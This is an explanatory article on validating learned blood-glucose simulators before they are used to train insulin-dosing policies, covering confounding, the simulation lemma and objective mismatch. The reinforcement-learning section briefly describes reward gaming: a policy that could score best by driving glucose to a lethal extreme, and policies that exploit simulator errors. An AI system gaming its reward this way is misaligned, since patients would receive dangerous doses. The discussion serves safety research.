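# Validating Learned Blood-Glucose Simulators Before Using Them to Train Treatment Policies

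## What a learned patient simulator is and how it produces a dose

A learned patient simulator is a computer model, fitted to patients' records, that predicts a patient's next physiological state from the current state and the treatment. In diabetes, the treatment is mostly insulin and the state is mostly the blood-glucose level. Researchers build these models because finding a good dosing rule takes a lot of trial and error, and errors with insulin can kill. A program can try thousands of doses on a simulator without harming anyone. But the simulator's mistakes carry over into the dosing rule, and a person may eventually inject the doses it recommends. Validating a simulator means finding those mistakes before using it to train a dosing rule.

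### Insulin, carbohydrate and time

Digestion turns carbohydrate into glucose, which passes from the gut into the blood. In a healthy person, the pancreas then releases insulin, a hormone that moves glucose into muscle and fat and reduces the liver's glucose production. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system has destroyed the cells that make insulin, so the patient has to get all of it from outside the body. In type 2 diabetes, the body makes too little insulin or responds to it poorly, and some patients eventually need insulin injections. Basal insulin is the background supply that keeps glucose steady overnight and between meals. A bolus is a larger, fast-acting dose that covers a meal or lowers high blood glucose.

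Food and insulin both take time to act. Merck Manuals' *Onset, Peak, and Duration of Action of Human Insulin Preparations* lists rapid-acting insulins with an onset of 5 to 15 minutes, a peak at 45 to 75 minutes and a duration of 3 to 5 hours. Dosing software often assumes that insulin acts for longer. In *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting*, Lee, Pop-Busui and colleagues (2024) ran Loop, an open-source system that people with diabetes assemble themselves, with its recommended adult setting of six hours of insulin activity and a meal absorption time of an hour and a half. Under those settings, a bolus keeps lowering glucose for hours after the meal has stopped raising it. Someone who sees a high reading 90 minutes after lunch and injects again is adding to a dose that has yet to produce most of its effect. Clinicians call the insulin that has yet to act "insulin on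 board".

Too much insulin is more immediately dangerous than too little. High glucose damages the eyes, nerves, kidneys and blood vessels over years. Low glucose, or hypoglycaemia (below 70 mg/dL, and clinically serious below 54), can lead to coma or death within hours, and an injected dose cannot be removed. Researchers build this asymmetry into their scoring. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020) uses a risk function that rates a glucose of 70 as badly as one of 280.

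### What the devices record

A continuous glucose monitor is a small sensor that measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, typically every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Its readings are a noisy estimate of blood glucose. They are usually summarized as time in range, the share of readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* (Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 adults with type 1 diabetes followed in a University of Manchester study averaged 68.0% of readings in range, 28.9% above it and 3.1% below.

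An insulin pump logs the basal rate and the size and time of each bolus. The carbohydrate record is less reliable because patients estimate the amounts and have to remember to enter them. *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that puts most patients' carbohydrate-counting errors between 20% and 40%. Products that measure insulin in the blood are not widely available, so a simulator has to infer it from the pump log. Illness, stress and unlogged snacks also change glucose levels, but the record doesn't identify them as causes. OhioT1DM, a public dataset used in many studies, contains eight weeks of sensor readings, insulin doses, self-reported meals and fitness-band data for 12 people.

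### The mealtime dose formula

Most patients work out a mealtime bolus, by hand or with a calculator in the pump, from a standard formula:

dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (current glucose − target glucose) ÷ correction factor − insulin on board

The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. The correction factor is the drop in glucose, in mg/dL, that one unit produces. Both are set for each person, and among the 13 adults in the Manchester data they averaged 9.1 grams and 32.1 mg/dL per unit.

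Suppose a patient with those average settings is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate, has a glucose of 200 mg/dL and a target of 140, and has no insulin on board. The patient needs 60 ÷ 9.1 = 6.6 units for the meal and (200 − 140) ÷ 32.1 = 1.9 units for the correction, or about 8.5 units in total. Overcounting the carbohydrate by 30% would add about 2 units, which, by the same correction factor, would lower glucose about 64 mg/dL more than intended. Carbohydrate ratios in that group ranged from 3.3 to 15.3 grams per unit, so the same 60 grams would require about 18 units for one person and 4 for another.

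The details vary slightly between experiments. For example, Lee and colleagues apply the correction only when glucose is above 150 and leave out insulin on board.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

The formula accounts for only one meal. Algorithms designed to improve on it treat dosing as a sequence of decisions, and their terminology comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with such sequences.

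The state is the information the algorithm uses to choose a treatment. Fox and colleagues used the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses in five-minute steps, 48 of each. The action is the treatment, here the amount of insulin to give now. A simulator predicts the next state from the current state and action. Feeding each prediction back in as the new state produces a long forecast, called a rollout. The reward is a number that scores each state, for example the risk function with its sign reversed, so that dangerous glucose gets a large negative reward. A policy is a rule that maps a state to an action. The mealtime formula is a policy, and so is a neural network with the same inputs and output.

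The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is slightly below one and makes later rewards count for less. Fox and colleagues set it to 0.99. At five-minute steps, a glucose value four hours away then counts about 0.62 times as much as the present one, which leaves a delayed low with plenty of weight.

### Mechanistic, neural and hybrid simulators

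The next-state prediction can come from physiology, from data or from a mixture of the two. A mechanistic simulator uses equations for the gut, liver, bloodstream and tissues, with parameters set for each virtual patient. The best-known example is the UVA/Padova simulator, developed at the universities of Virginia and Padova. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* describes how the simulator's developers created 300 virtual patients, 100 each of adults, adolescents and children, by sampling parameters from distributions for the population with type 1 diabetes. They also modelled errors in the glucose sensor and pump. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of automated insulin delivery.

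A neural simulator learns to predict glucose from data rather than calculating it from equations of physiology. *Generative deep learning for the development of a type 1 diabetes simulator* (Mujahid, Contreras and colleagues, 2024) describes a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained in competition. The first network takes estimates of the insulin in the blood and the carbohydrate entering it, and generates 18 glucose values covering the next 90 minutes. The second tries to tell those values from real ones, and the first improves until the difference is hard to detect. Mujahid and colleagues argue that mechanistic simulators are limited because nobody can write an equation for every habit, illness, medication or menstrual cycle that affects glucose, whereas a network can learn the combined effect from data.

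Hybrid simulators keep some equations and fit the rest. Deng, Arao and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation*, fitted a neural network to six people in OhioT1DM, and penalised it both for missing the recorded glucose and for breaking a set of physiological equations known as the Roy-Parker model. With the exercise terms left out, the central equation is

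dG/dt = −p₁(G − G_b) − X·G + u/V

where G is glucose, G_b its resting level, u the rate at which carbohydrate arrives, V the volume it spreads through, and X the action of insulin, which builds up after insulin enters the blood. The parameters come from the patient's data, but Deng and colleagues confined each to between 0.2 and 1.8 times a reference value, so none can change sign. Extra insulin can therefore only lower the glucose that the equations predict. How far it lowers it depends on the fit.

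A simulator of any of these kinds becomes a digital twin when its makers fit it to one patient. ReplayBG, described in *PhysioSeq2Seq* (2026), is a mechanistic twin that needs only a person's sensor, meal and insulin data. The choice of family matters most for doses unlike those in the data. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in their review, *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, that mechanistic models extrapolate more safely but have parameters that are hard to estimate for an individual, while purely data-driven models adapt well to individuals but generalise poorly. *Digital Twin Applications in Diabetes Management*, a scoping review, found data-driven models, the most common kind, in half of the studies it covered.

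### The virtual patient in most experiments

UVA/Padova has a second use that is easy to confuse with the first. In most experiments on learned simulators, it stands in for real patients. Researchers generate records from its virtual people, fit a learned simulator to those records, have an algorithm choose doses using the learned simulator, and then test those doses on the virtual people. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) gives the usual reason for not testing on real patients, which is that insulin dosing is too safety-critical.

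An experimenter can give a virtual patient 8 units of insulin, note the result, rewind and give 14, so the true effect of every dose is available for comparison. Academic groups mostly use Simglucose, a free Python version of the UVA/Padova simulator with 30 virtual patients. Yamagata, O'Kane and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1 Diabetes Blood Glucose Control*, point out that each virtual patient in the version they used has fixed parameters, while real people vary from meal to meal and day to day. Newer releases of the full simulator add variation over the day, according to *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec*. Researchers have separately tested whether UVA/Padova itself matches real patients by comparing it with trials.

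### Choosing a dose by planning

A planner uses the simulator at the moment of dosing. Lee and colleagues tested a very simple one. Each time a virtual patient eats, the program draws 50 candidate boluses at random between zero and that patient's maximum, which is the dose for a meal with 40% of the day's carbohydrate. The forecasting model produces a four-hour glucose curve for each candidate. The program converts every point on the curve to a risk score, adds up the scores, giving later points less weight, and delivers the bolus with the lowest total.

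The forecast covers four hours because a shorter one misses much of the insulin's delayed effect, which makes large doses look better than they are. Even four hours can be too short. Yamagata and colleagues built a planner that compared six candidate doses over that span. It gave three of its nine virtual patients too much insulin in the evening because the low that followed came in the early morning, after the forecast ended. For one of the three, an adolescent, glucose reached an extreme value before the end of the day on all 30 simulated test days.

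Planners can also include safeguards. Yamagata and colleagues averaged the risk over forecasts from five networks, so a dose tended to score worse when the forecasts differed. Cai and colleagues constrained their model so that more insulin always lowers predicted glucose and more carbohydrate always raises it. Their planner penalises predicted glucose below the target up to five times as heavily as glucose above it, penalises changes from the previous dose for the same meal, and limits the final bolus according to the insulin on board.

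### Choosing a dose by reinforcement learning

With reinforcement learning, the program trains a policy on the simulator in advance, and the trained policy can then produce a dose directly from the patient's state.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, did this with a learned simulator. They fitted what they call a patient model to the hospital records of 12,981 people with type 2 diabetes, dividing each day into seven periods around meals and bedtime, and then trained the policy on it. Each run starts from the state of a recorded patient. The policy outputs an insulin dose, the patient model returns a predicted next state and a reward, and the cycle repeats. Any predicted glucose below 70 receives the minimum reward of −1. After each batch of runs, the training algorithm makes the policy more likely to choose doses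 with a high total reward. Another term in the training pulls the policy's doses towards those the clinicians gave, to keep them within a reasonable range. The finished system also plans ahead by running the patient model through the next day and keeping the dose sequences with the highest predicted value.

Fox and colleagues trained their policies directly on UVA/Padova instead of on a learned simulator. Their experiments covered more than 2.1 million hours of simulated life, or about 240 years, which would be impractical to collect from real patients. Every reward in their scheme was negative, so a policy that drove glucose to a dangerous extreme as fast as possible would have scored best, because that ended the run and stopped the losses. To prevent this, they added a penalty of 100,000 for any run in which glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000 mg/dL. Training can also produce policies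 that exploit a simulator's errors, if those errors raise the score.

### Doses the record does not contain

Both methods depend on forecasts for doses that nobody gave. For most patients, the behaviour policy (the dosing rule in use when the data were recorded) is close to the mealtime formula, so recorded insulin rises and falls with recorded carbohydrate. Lee and colleagues describe this relation as often nearly linear. The record of the patient in the worked example would show 60-gram meals with about 6.6 units, plus or minus a correction, and hardly ever with the 2 or 10 units that a planner tries at every meal.

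Two models can agree at a patient's usual insulin doses and disagree at others. Suppose that each gram of carbohydrate really raises this patient's glucose by 4 mg/dL and each unit of insulin lowers it by 32.1. For a 60-gram meal with the usual 6.6 units, the correct model predicts a net rise of about 28. A model in which insulin does nothing and each gram raises glucose by 0.47 also predicts a rise of 28, and it agrees with the correct model on every meal that the patient dosed by the carbohydrate ratio. But if the patient takes 10 units for the same meal, starting from a glucose of 140, the correct model predicts 59, which is hypoglycaemia, and the other still predicts 168.

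Some variation in real records, such as correction doses and miscounted meals, helps to separate the two, but part of it is misleading. Patients often take insulin when glucose is already high or rising, and Ibrahim and colleagues warn that a model may learn from this to associate insulin with high glucose. *Validating medical digital twins for clinical decision support* adds more generally that small biases can look acceptable under past dosing and still produce unsafe control under a new policy. Any evidence about a learned patient simulator therefore needs to address whether its predictions hold for doses that the record does not contain.

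## How prediction error becomes a wrong dose in theory

### Many models fit the same record

A record of usual doses can fit many more models than the two compared earlier, and some of them give dangerous advice. Suppose that each gram of carbohydrate raises a patient's glucose by 4 mg/dL, that each unit of insulin lowers it by 40, and that the patient always takes 1 unit per 10 grams. The example covers only the total effect of a meal and a dose, after both have finished acting. A simple model of this patient has one coefficient for carbohydrate, a, and one for insulin, b:

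change in glucose = a × carbohydrate − b × insulin

Because the recorded insulin is always a tenth of the carbohydrate, the right-hand side equals (a − b/10) × carbohydrate. We can therefore learn only the value of a − b/10 from the record, which is zero for this patient. Any pair in which b is ten times a gives zero, including the true pair, 4 and 40, and a wrong pair such as 2.5 and 25. A longer record with the same ratio of insulin to carbohydrate can't distinguish these models.

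They give different doses when there is no meal. If the patient's glucose is 240 mg/dL, the target is 120, and each unit of insulin actually lowers glucose by 40, the right dose is 120 ÷ 40 = 3 units. The model with a meal effect of 2.5 and an insulin effect of 25 gives 120 ÷ 25 = 4.8 units and predicts a glucose of 120. That dose would actually lower glucose by 192, to 48, which is clinically serious hypoglycaemia. A model with a meal effect of 6 and an insulin effect of 60 also fits the record, but it gives 2 units and leaves the patient at 160. Underestimating the effect of insulin is therefore more dangerous than overestimating it, because it leads to overdoses.

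A model can also fit every recorded meal with the signs of both effects wrong, for example if carbohydrate lowers glucose by 1 mg/dL per gram and insulin raises it by 10 mg/dL per unit. Using this model to choose a dose at 240 mg/dL would lead to giving no insulin, because it predicts that any dose would raise glucose further. This can happen in practice. Lee and colleagues trained a neural network that predicted a rise in glucose after insulin.

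The difference in speed between insulin and carbohydrate action helps only if the modeller knows the shape of each curve in advance. If a network has to learn both curves, the data for every minute after a meal contain only the carbohydrate's effect minus the effect of one unit of insulin per 10 grams, and the network can divide that difference between the two in any number of ways. A mechanistic model with fixed absorption curves has fewer ways to divide it.

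### What ordinary dosing mistakes reveal

Real patients don't dose this exactly, and their mistakes contain information. Suppose that every meal has 60 grams of carbohydrate and that the dose is off by up to 20% in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. The dose then varies around 6 units with a standard deviation of 1.2 ÷ √3 = 0.69 units. The model with 2.5 and 25 misjudges each of those extra or missing units by 15 mg/dL, which gives its predictions an error with a standard deviation of 10.4. If everything else that affects glucose adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 20, the RMSE of the true model is 20, and that of the wrong model is

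√(20² + 10.4²) = 22.5

The wrong-signed model does much worse, with an RMSE of 40. With ordinary variation in dosing, a reversed effect can therefore raise the RMSE sharply, while one that is too weak barely raises it. A developer with a real record also doesn't know that 20 is the best possible score, so 22.5 looks respectable. A network whose insulin effect is too weak can even score better than the true model if it explains slightly more of the other variation. Reducing the noise from 20 to 17 gives it an RMSE of 19.9.

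In principle, a statistician could still recover the right coefficient from these mistakes. With 100 such meals, a regression would estimate the effect of a unit of insulin with a standard error of about 3 mg/dL, easily small enough to distinguish an effect of 25 mg/dL from one of 40. But this assumes that the log contains the true carbohydrate. If the patient miscounts a 60-gram meal as 70 grams, logs 70 and takes 7 units, the log again shows exactly one unit per 10 grams, and the effects of insulin and carbohydrate are as inseparable as before. The calculation also assumes that the dosing errors are unrelated to anything else that affects glucose.

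### Corrections given when glucose is already high

Whatever prompts a patient to take a correction dose often continues to affect glucose after the injection, which statisticians call confounding. Suppose the same patient eats a 40-gram snack without logging it, which will raise glucose by 160 mg/dL in total. When glucose has climbed by 60, from 120 to 180, the patient notices and injects 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 units. The rest of the snack then raises glucose by 100 and the insulin lowers it by 60, leaving glucose at 220. The log shows 1.5 units, no food and a rise of 40 mg/dL. From this episode, a model would learn that insulin raises glucose by about 27 mg/dL per unit.

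For a straight-line model with insulin as its only input, the size of the distortion follows a standard formula:

estimated effect = true effect + covariance(insulin, unrecorded influence) ÷ variance(insulin)

The true effect here is −40. If doses tend to be larger when something unrecorded is pushing glucose up, the second term is positive, and insulin looks weaker than it is. Exercise distorts the estimate in the same direction. If someone takes less insulin before a run and doesn't log the run, their record shows a small dose followed by a large fall in glucose. A bigger dataset makes the estimate more precise but doesn't shrink the second term.

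Giving the model the current glucose level and its recent trend removes some of the confounding, because the model can then compare moments when glucose was equally high. But if the patient follows the dosing formula, glucose and carbohydrate together determine the dose, so the record contains only one dose for any given glucose level and meal size. The model then has no other dose to compare it with. When patients do depart from the formula, it is often for reasons the log doesn't record, such as feeling that an illness is coming on.

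### Varying the inputs on purpose

Engineers who model factories or aircraft usually avoid these problems by varying each input separately, over a wide range, and recording what happens. They call this variation input excitation. Lee and colleagues credit a 2009 paper on the subject by Finan and colleagues with first pointing out the problem in linear models of diabetes.

*Identification of Empirical Dynamic Models From Type 1 Diabetes Subject Data* (Finan, Palerm and colleagues, 2008), an earlier study by the same group, shows how little a forecast can depend on insulin. The researchers fitted linear models to several days of records from each of two people, some using only past glucose and others also using insulin and meals. Adding insulin and meals did not significantly improve the forecasts, in the statistical sense, on the half of the data kept for validation. It did improve them when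 the data came from a physiological simulator given the same insulin and meals, without exercise or stress. In the real records, a model that ignored insulin was about as accurate as one that included it, even though it would be useless for choosing a dose.

*Pre-Filtering The Insulin Input Improves The Quality Of Empirical Models* (2007), a conference abstract from the same research project, describes a real case close to the worked example. The researchers fitted linear models to records from people with type 1 diabetes. Some models received insulin as it entered the skin, in five-minute pulses, and others received an estimate of how fast it reached the blood or how much was there. Using the estimates made little or no difference to forecasts 30, 60 or 120 minutes ahead, so accuracy alone would have been little reason to prefer them. But it made the fitted insulin effect substantially stronger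 and closer to the range the researchers considered reasonable from clinical experience. They expected the stronger effect to prevent aggressive doses that could lead to hypoglycaemia.

*Human-Friendly and Control-Relevant Modeling for a Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* (2008) reports that records from everyday care or typical clinical studies are generally inadequate for fitting glucose models. It also points out that larger and more frequent changes in insulin would make the records more informative but push glucose further from its target. A gentler option is to separate meals and boluses in time, because a dose taken well before a meal leaves a period in which only the insulin is acting. *Identification of Individualized Empirical Models of Carbohydrate and Insulin Effects* (2014) used a database with this separation, which made it possible to estimate a unique effect for each.

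### Errors that add up over a forecast

The worked example treated a dose as having one total effect, but most simulators produce a long forecast by rollout, and small errors can add up. The model with 2.5 and 25 predicts that 4.8 units will bring glucose to 120, when they really bring it to 48, so its final error is 72 mg/dL. If the insulin acts for six hours, or 72 five-minute steps, the average error is only 1 mg/dL per step. Sensor noise can easily hide an error that small, so the model would look excellent in a test of its next-step predictions.

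How fast the total grows depends on what the simulator does with an error it has already made. Let d be the gap between predicted and real glucose, let each step add a new error of 1 mg/dL, and let the simulator carry over a fraction λ of the existing gap:

next d = λ × d + 1

With λ = 1, the gap after 72 steps (six hours) is 72 mg/dL. With λ = 0.98, it is about 38 mg/dL, because the simulator pulls glucose towards a resting level, which shrinks the existing gap a little at every step. With λ = 1.02, it is about 158 mg/dL. Physiological equations usually include a pull towards a resting level, but a neural network may not learn one. Random, independent errors partly cancel, so if they have a standard deviation of 1 mg/dL per step and λ = 1, the standard deviation of the gap after six hours is only about 8.5 mg/dL. Errors from a misjudged insulin effect don't cancel, because they have the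 same sign for as long as the dose is active.

*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) divides the error in a simulated reward into two parts. Response error is the simulator's error when it starts from the correct state. State-displacement error arises because earlier errors have moved the simulator to the wrong state. If the simulated glucose has drifted to 120 mg/dL while the patient's is 70, the simulator will mispredict the effect of the next dose even if it models the response to insulin at 120 perfectly.

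Some simulators predict probabilities instead of a single value. A common measure of their error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the simulator's probability for any event and the true probability. If the real chance of hypoglycaemia at the next step is 3% and the simulator predicts 2%, the distance is at least 0.01. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that if the one-step distance is at most e at every step, the distance after H steps is at most H × e, and never more than 1. An e of 0.01 could therefore grow to 0.48 over the 48 steps of a four-hour forecast.

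*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) obtains a slightly better figure by tracking the overlap, the share of probability on which the two distributions agree. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − e of the overlap, so at least (1 − e)ᵗ remains after t steps. For e = 0.01, the guaranteed overlap is 62% after four hours and under 6% after a day. These are worst cases, but they mean that a small next-step error does not by itself guarantee an accurate simulation of a full day of treatment.

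Finan and colleagues suggested that next-step error is "perhaps the wrong criterion" for a model meant for control, because insulin acts much more slowly than the sensor takes readings. They fitted their models to errors 15 or 30 minutes ahead instead, but this made no significant difference for the two real patients. On a scale where 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is no better than always predicting the average, the models scored between 41% and 62% at 30 minutes and between −17% and 17% at two hours. Accumulated error can't explain all of that decline, because some of it comes from food and activity during the two hours that no forecast could have anticipated.

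### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, from *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002), uses a limit on a simulator's next-step error to limit how wrong the simulator can be about a whole policy. The original version limits the error in the probability of moving from any state to any other under any action. Later researchers restated the lemma using total variation, which gives a simpler formula.

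The value of a policy, V, is the expected total of its discounted rewards from a given state. Let each reward lie between 0 and Rmax, so that V can't exceed Rmax/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Suppose that the simulator knows the rewards exactly and that its next-step predictions are within a total variation distance e of reality in every state and for every action. Then, for any policy, the value calculated in the simulator differs from the real value by at most

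γ × e × Rmax ÷ (1 − γ)²

Lobel and Parr reproduce a short proof, which goes as follows. In any state s, the value is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. If P is the real distribution of next states, P̂ the simulator's, and V̂ the value in the simulator, the immediate rewards cancel and the gap is

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ × [average of V under P − average of V under P̂] + γ × [average of V − V̂ under P̂]

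The first bracket is the effect of one wrong prediction. At worst, the simulator moves a share e of the probability from the most valuable state to the least valuable one, which changes the average by at most e × Rmax/(1 − γ). The second bracket is the gap that already exists at the next state, and it can't exceed D, the largest gap in any state. Since this holds for every s, it also holds for the state where the gap is largest:

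D ≤ γ × e × Rmax ÷ (1 − γ) + γ × D

Moving γ × D to the left-hand side and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how large an error in value a single wrong prediction can cause, and the other reflects the number of predictions.

With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments of Fox and colleagues, and a maximum reward of 1, a policy's value can't exceed 100. If e is 0.01, the lemma allows an error in that value of up to 0.99 × 0.01 ÷ 0.01² = 99. So even if a simulator is never off by more than one percentage point at any step, the lemma doesn't rule out that it will score a nearly worthless policy as nearly perfect.

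This limit is pessimistic partly because its proof counts a new 1% of misplaced probability at every step, even after all of the probability has been misplaced. Lobel and Parr instead tracked how much the simulated and real distributions still overlap, which reduced the limit to about 49.7 out of 100 for the same numbers. They also proved that no smaller limit is possible. In a glucose version of their worst case, the simulator keeps a patient in range forever, earning a reward of 1 at each step, while the real patient has a 1% chance every five minutes of entering a state with no reward and never leaving it. The policy's value is 100 in the simulator, but its true value is about 50.

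Shorter plans have tighter error guarantees. For a four-hour plan of 48 steps without discounting, Lobel and Parr's formula limits the error to 9.7, compared with a highest possible total of 48. But a short plan can miss a low that occurs late, as Yamagata and colleagues' planner did.

The lemma limits how far a single policy's value in the simulator can be from its real value. Training picks the policy that does best in the simulator. That policy's real value can fall short of the best achievable by up to twice the lemma's limit, because the simulator may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the chosen one, each by the full limit. Even with Lobel and Parr's improved limit, the possible loss is 99.5 out of 100. To keep it below 10, e would have to be about 0.0005.

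### In every state and for every action

The lemma requires accuracy for every dose a policy might try, in every state it might reach. An RMSE on held-out data averages errors only over the states patients reached and the doses they took there. In the original example, the model with 2.5 and 25 has no error on the recorded meals but an error of 72 mg/dL for 4.8 units without food, so its RMSE of zero on those meals cannot be used as e in the formula.

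Total variation is also an awkward measure for glucose because it ignores how far apart two predictions are. If a simulator predicts exactly 121 mg/dL and the real value is exactly 120, the total variation distance is 1, the maximum, the same as if the real value were 40. The measure is less extreme when readings are random, but it is still strict. If the next reading varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 2 mg/dL, an error of 0.05 mg/dL in that mean is enough to make e equal 0.01. The lemma is therefore more useful for glucose as a way to identify what a test has to cover than as a way to calculate a safety margin.

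Kearns and Singh could meet the condition because their algorithm gathers its own data. In a state it has visited before, it takes the action it has tried least often there, and it counts the state as known only after trying every action many times. It treats all other states as a single state with zero reward, so reaching them can't raise a policy's score. Nobody could collect insulin data this way, because that would mean giving a patient every possible dose repeatedly at every glucose level. Assigning zero reward to unfamiliar states, however, doesn't require any experiments.

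*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a second version of the lemma that suits recorded data better. It replaces the error in every state and action with the average error on the recorded data, and adds a term that grows as the new policy departs from the behaviour policy, which produced the recorded doses. Accuracy on held-out records can help to establish the first term. A policy that copies the recorded doses gets the best guarantee but cannot improve on them. Wang and colleagues' training, which pulls the policy towards clinicians' doses, is a compromise between a strong guarantee and room for improvement.

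An exact formula shows which errors matter most. Jamieson, in a 2026 University of Washington lecture on reinforcement learning, writes the error in a policy's value as

γ × (I − γP̂)⁻¹ × (P − P̂) × V

The last two factors give the one-step error in each state, measured as the resulting error in expected value. The inverse matrix adds these errors up, weighted by how often the policy visits each state in the simulator, with later visits counting for less. An error in a state that the policy never visits has no effect. An error at a glucose of 75, just before a possible low, can distort the value estimate far more than an error of the same size at 150. Different policies visit different states, so a simulator can be accurate enough for one policy and dangerously wrong for another.

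### Picking the dose with the luckiest error

A planner that picks the dose with the highest simulated score tends to pick one that the simulator has overrated. Suppose it compares 50 equally good doses, and the simulator scores each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 10. The scores are right on average, but the planner picks the highest, and the highest of 50 such errors is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above zero. The chosen dose therefore looks, on average, about 22 points better than it is.

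This excess grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 13 points for 6 doses to about 32 for 1,000. Reinforcement learning searches far more candidates, because it compares entire sequences of doses over many simulated days.

In this example the mistake only causes disappointment, since all the doses are equally good. It becomes harmful when errors are larger for unfamiliar doses, as one would expect of a model fitted to records. Suppose 25 of the 50 doses are familiar, with a true score of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 2. The other 25 are unfamiliar and worse, with a true score of −20 and errors with a standard deviation of 20. The planner then picks an unfamiliar dose about 95% of the time, because at least one of the 25 nearly always has a favourable error large enough to give it the highest predicted score.

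Treating the errors as independent is a simplification. A simulator that is wrong about 8 units will usually be wrong about 8.1 units in the same way, so 50 neighbouring doses offer fewer than 50 separate chances of a lucky error. But if the simulator underestimates insulin's effect at every dose, every large dose looks safer than it is. Averaging five networks, as Yamagata and colleagues did, would reduce the 22-point excess to about 10 if the networks' errors were independent, but it can't remove a mistake that all five learned from the same record.

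*Predict the Reward, Not the World* shows, without assuming independence, that if every candidate's score is within some margin of its true value, the chosen candidate is at most twice that margin worse than the best one. If the best candidate is better than every other by more than twice the margin, the planner is certain to choose it. As with the simulation lemma, the error margin has to hold for every candidate, including doses that no patient took.

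*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) warns that a policy may steer toward the small fraction of states in which an otherwise accurate model is wrong. It also notes that a policy may act in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors. Average accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to how much a model's errors will affect the policy.

### Better forecasts and worse policies

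If a more accurate simulator is not always more useful for training a policy, choosing the one with the lowest prediction error may lead to worse doses. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem objective mismatch. The model is trained to predict the next state, but users judge the result by the reward that a policy earns with it, and the model's training does not take that reward into account.

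Lambert and colleagues tested the connection on two standard simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged figure run. They collected 1,000 learned models for the first task and 2,400 for the second, and compared the reward achieved using each model with the model's likelihood, which measures the probability it assigns to the next states in a set of test data. On data from expert runs, models with a higher likelihood tended to produce higher rewards, but data spread across the whole range of possible states showed no clear trend. For some models of the pole task, reward peaked at a very different point in training from where prediction error was lowest, so stopping at the lowest error would have missed the best controller.

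They then took a model of the pole task that earned a reward of 176 and tried to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. They adjusted only the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, and heavily penalized any drop in likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood improved slightly. The altered model led to much the same planned movements as the original except at one moment, when a small difference changed the outcome. The experiment proves that a good likelihood can't rule out such failures, but it gives little evidence of how common they are, because ordinary training isn't designed to cause them.

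These tasks have little to do with diabetes, but Lee and colleagues found a similar reversal for insulin on virtual patients, where the more accurate of two forecasting models controlled glucose less well. The worked example shows how this can happen. Most of the record consists of ordinary ups and downs of glucose under the usual doses, so a model gains accuracy mainly by predicting those. It loses little accuracy by misjudging the effect of an unusual dose, but a planner needs an accurate estimate of that effect.

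One remedy is to focus training on the states and actions that matter for the task. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to data close to the best known trajectory, and the controller then learned the pole task from fewer examples. But the method requires knowing the best trajectory in advance, and performance fell when the training data stayed too close to it, because the model could no longer handle small departures. Eysenbach and colleagues instead train the model and the policy together on a single objective, a lower bound on the policy's actual reward.

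*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the solutions proposed since then and still described the best way to learn a model as unresolved. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) adds that the mismatch is often tolerable while the task stays the same, because the model only has to be accurate for what the policy already does, but that it becomes critical when the environment changes. An infection can be such a change for a person with diabetes. It often raises the need for insulin within a day or two, and the policy then has to choose doses that were rare or absent in the data.

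## Accuracy tests on held-out records

Developers usually test a learned simulator by hiding part of the record during training, called held-out data, and then comparing the model's predictions with the hidden readings. The test is inexpensive, needs no new patients and catches many faults. But a good score is mainly evidence that the model is accurate at the patients' usual doses.

### Splitting the record

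Developers can hold out later days or whole patients. Holding out later days tests whether a model stays accurate for people whose earlier data it was trained on. In *The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management*, Emerson, McConville and Guy (2023) trained their models on the first 90% of each participant's record and split the most recent 10% between choosing the models' settings and final testing. In *A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics*, Roquemen-Echeverri, Kushner and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of 394 people from a four-week exercise study. They fitted each twin to the first two weeks and tested it on the remaining days.

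Holding out patients tests whether a model works for people whose data it wasn't trained on. *PhysioSeq2Seq* split people from one exercise study into groups of 348 for training, 75 for choosing settings and 74 for testing. Mujahid and colleagues left out one patient at a time, so each virtual patient came from a network trained only on other people's data. A simulator for new patients needs this kind of test, but a digital twin doesn't, because its makers always have data on the person it represents.

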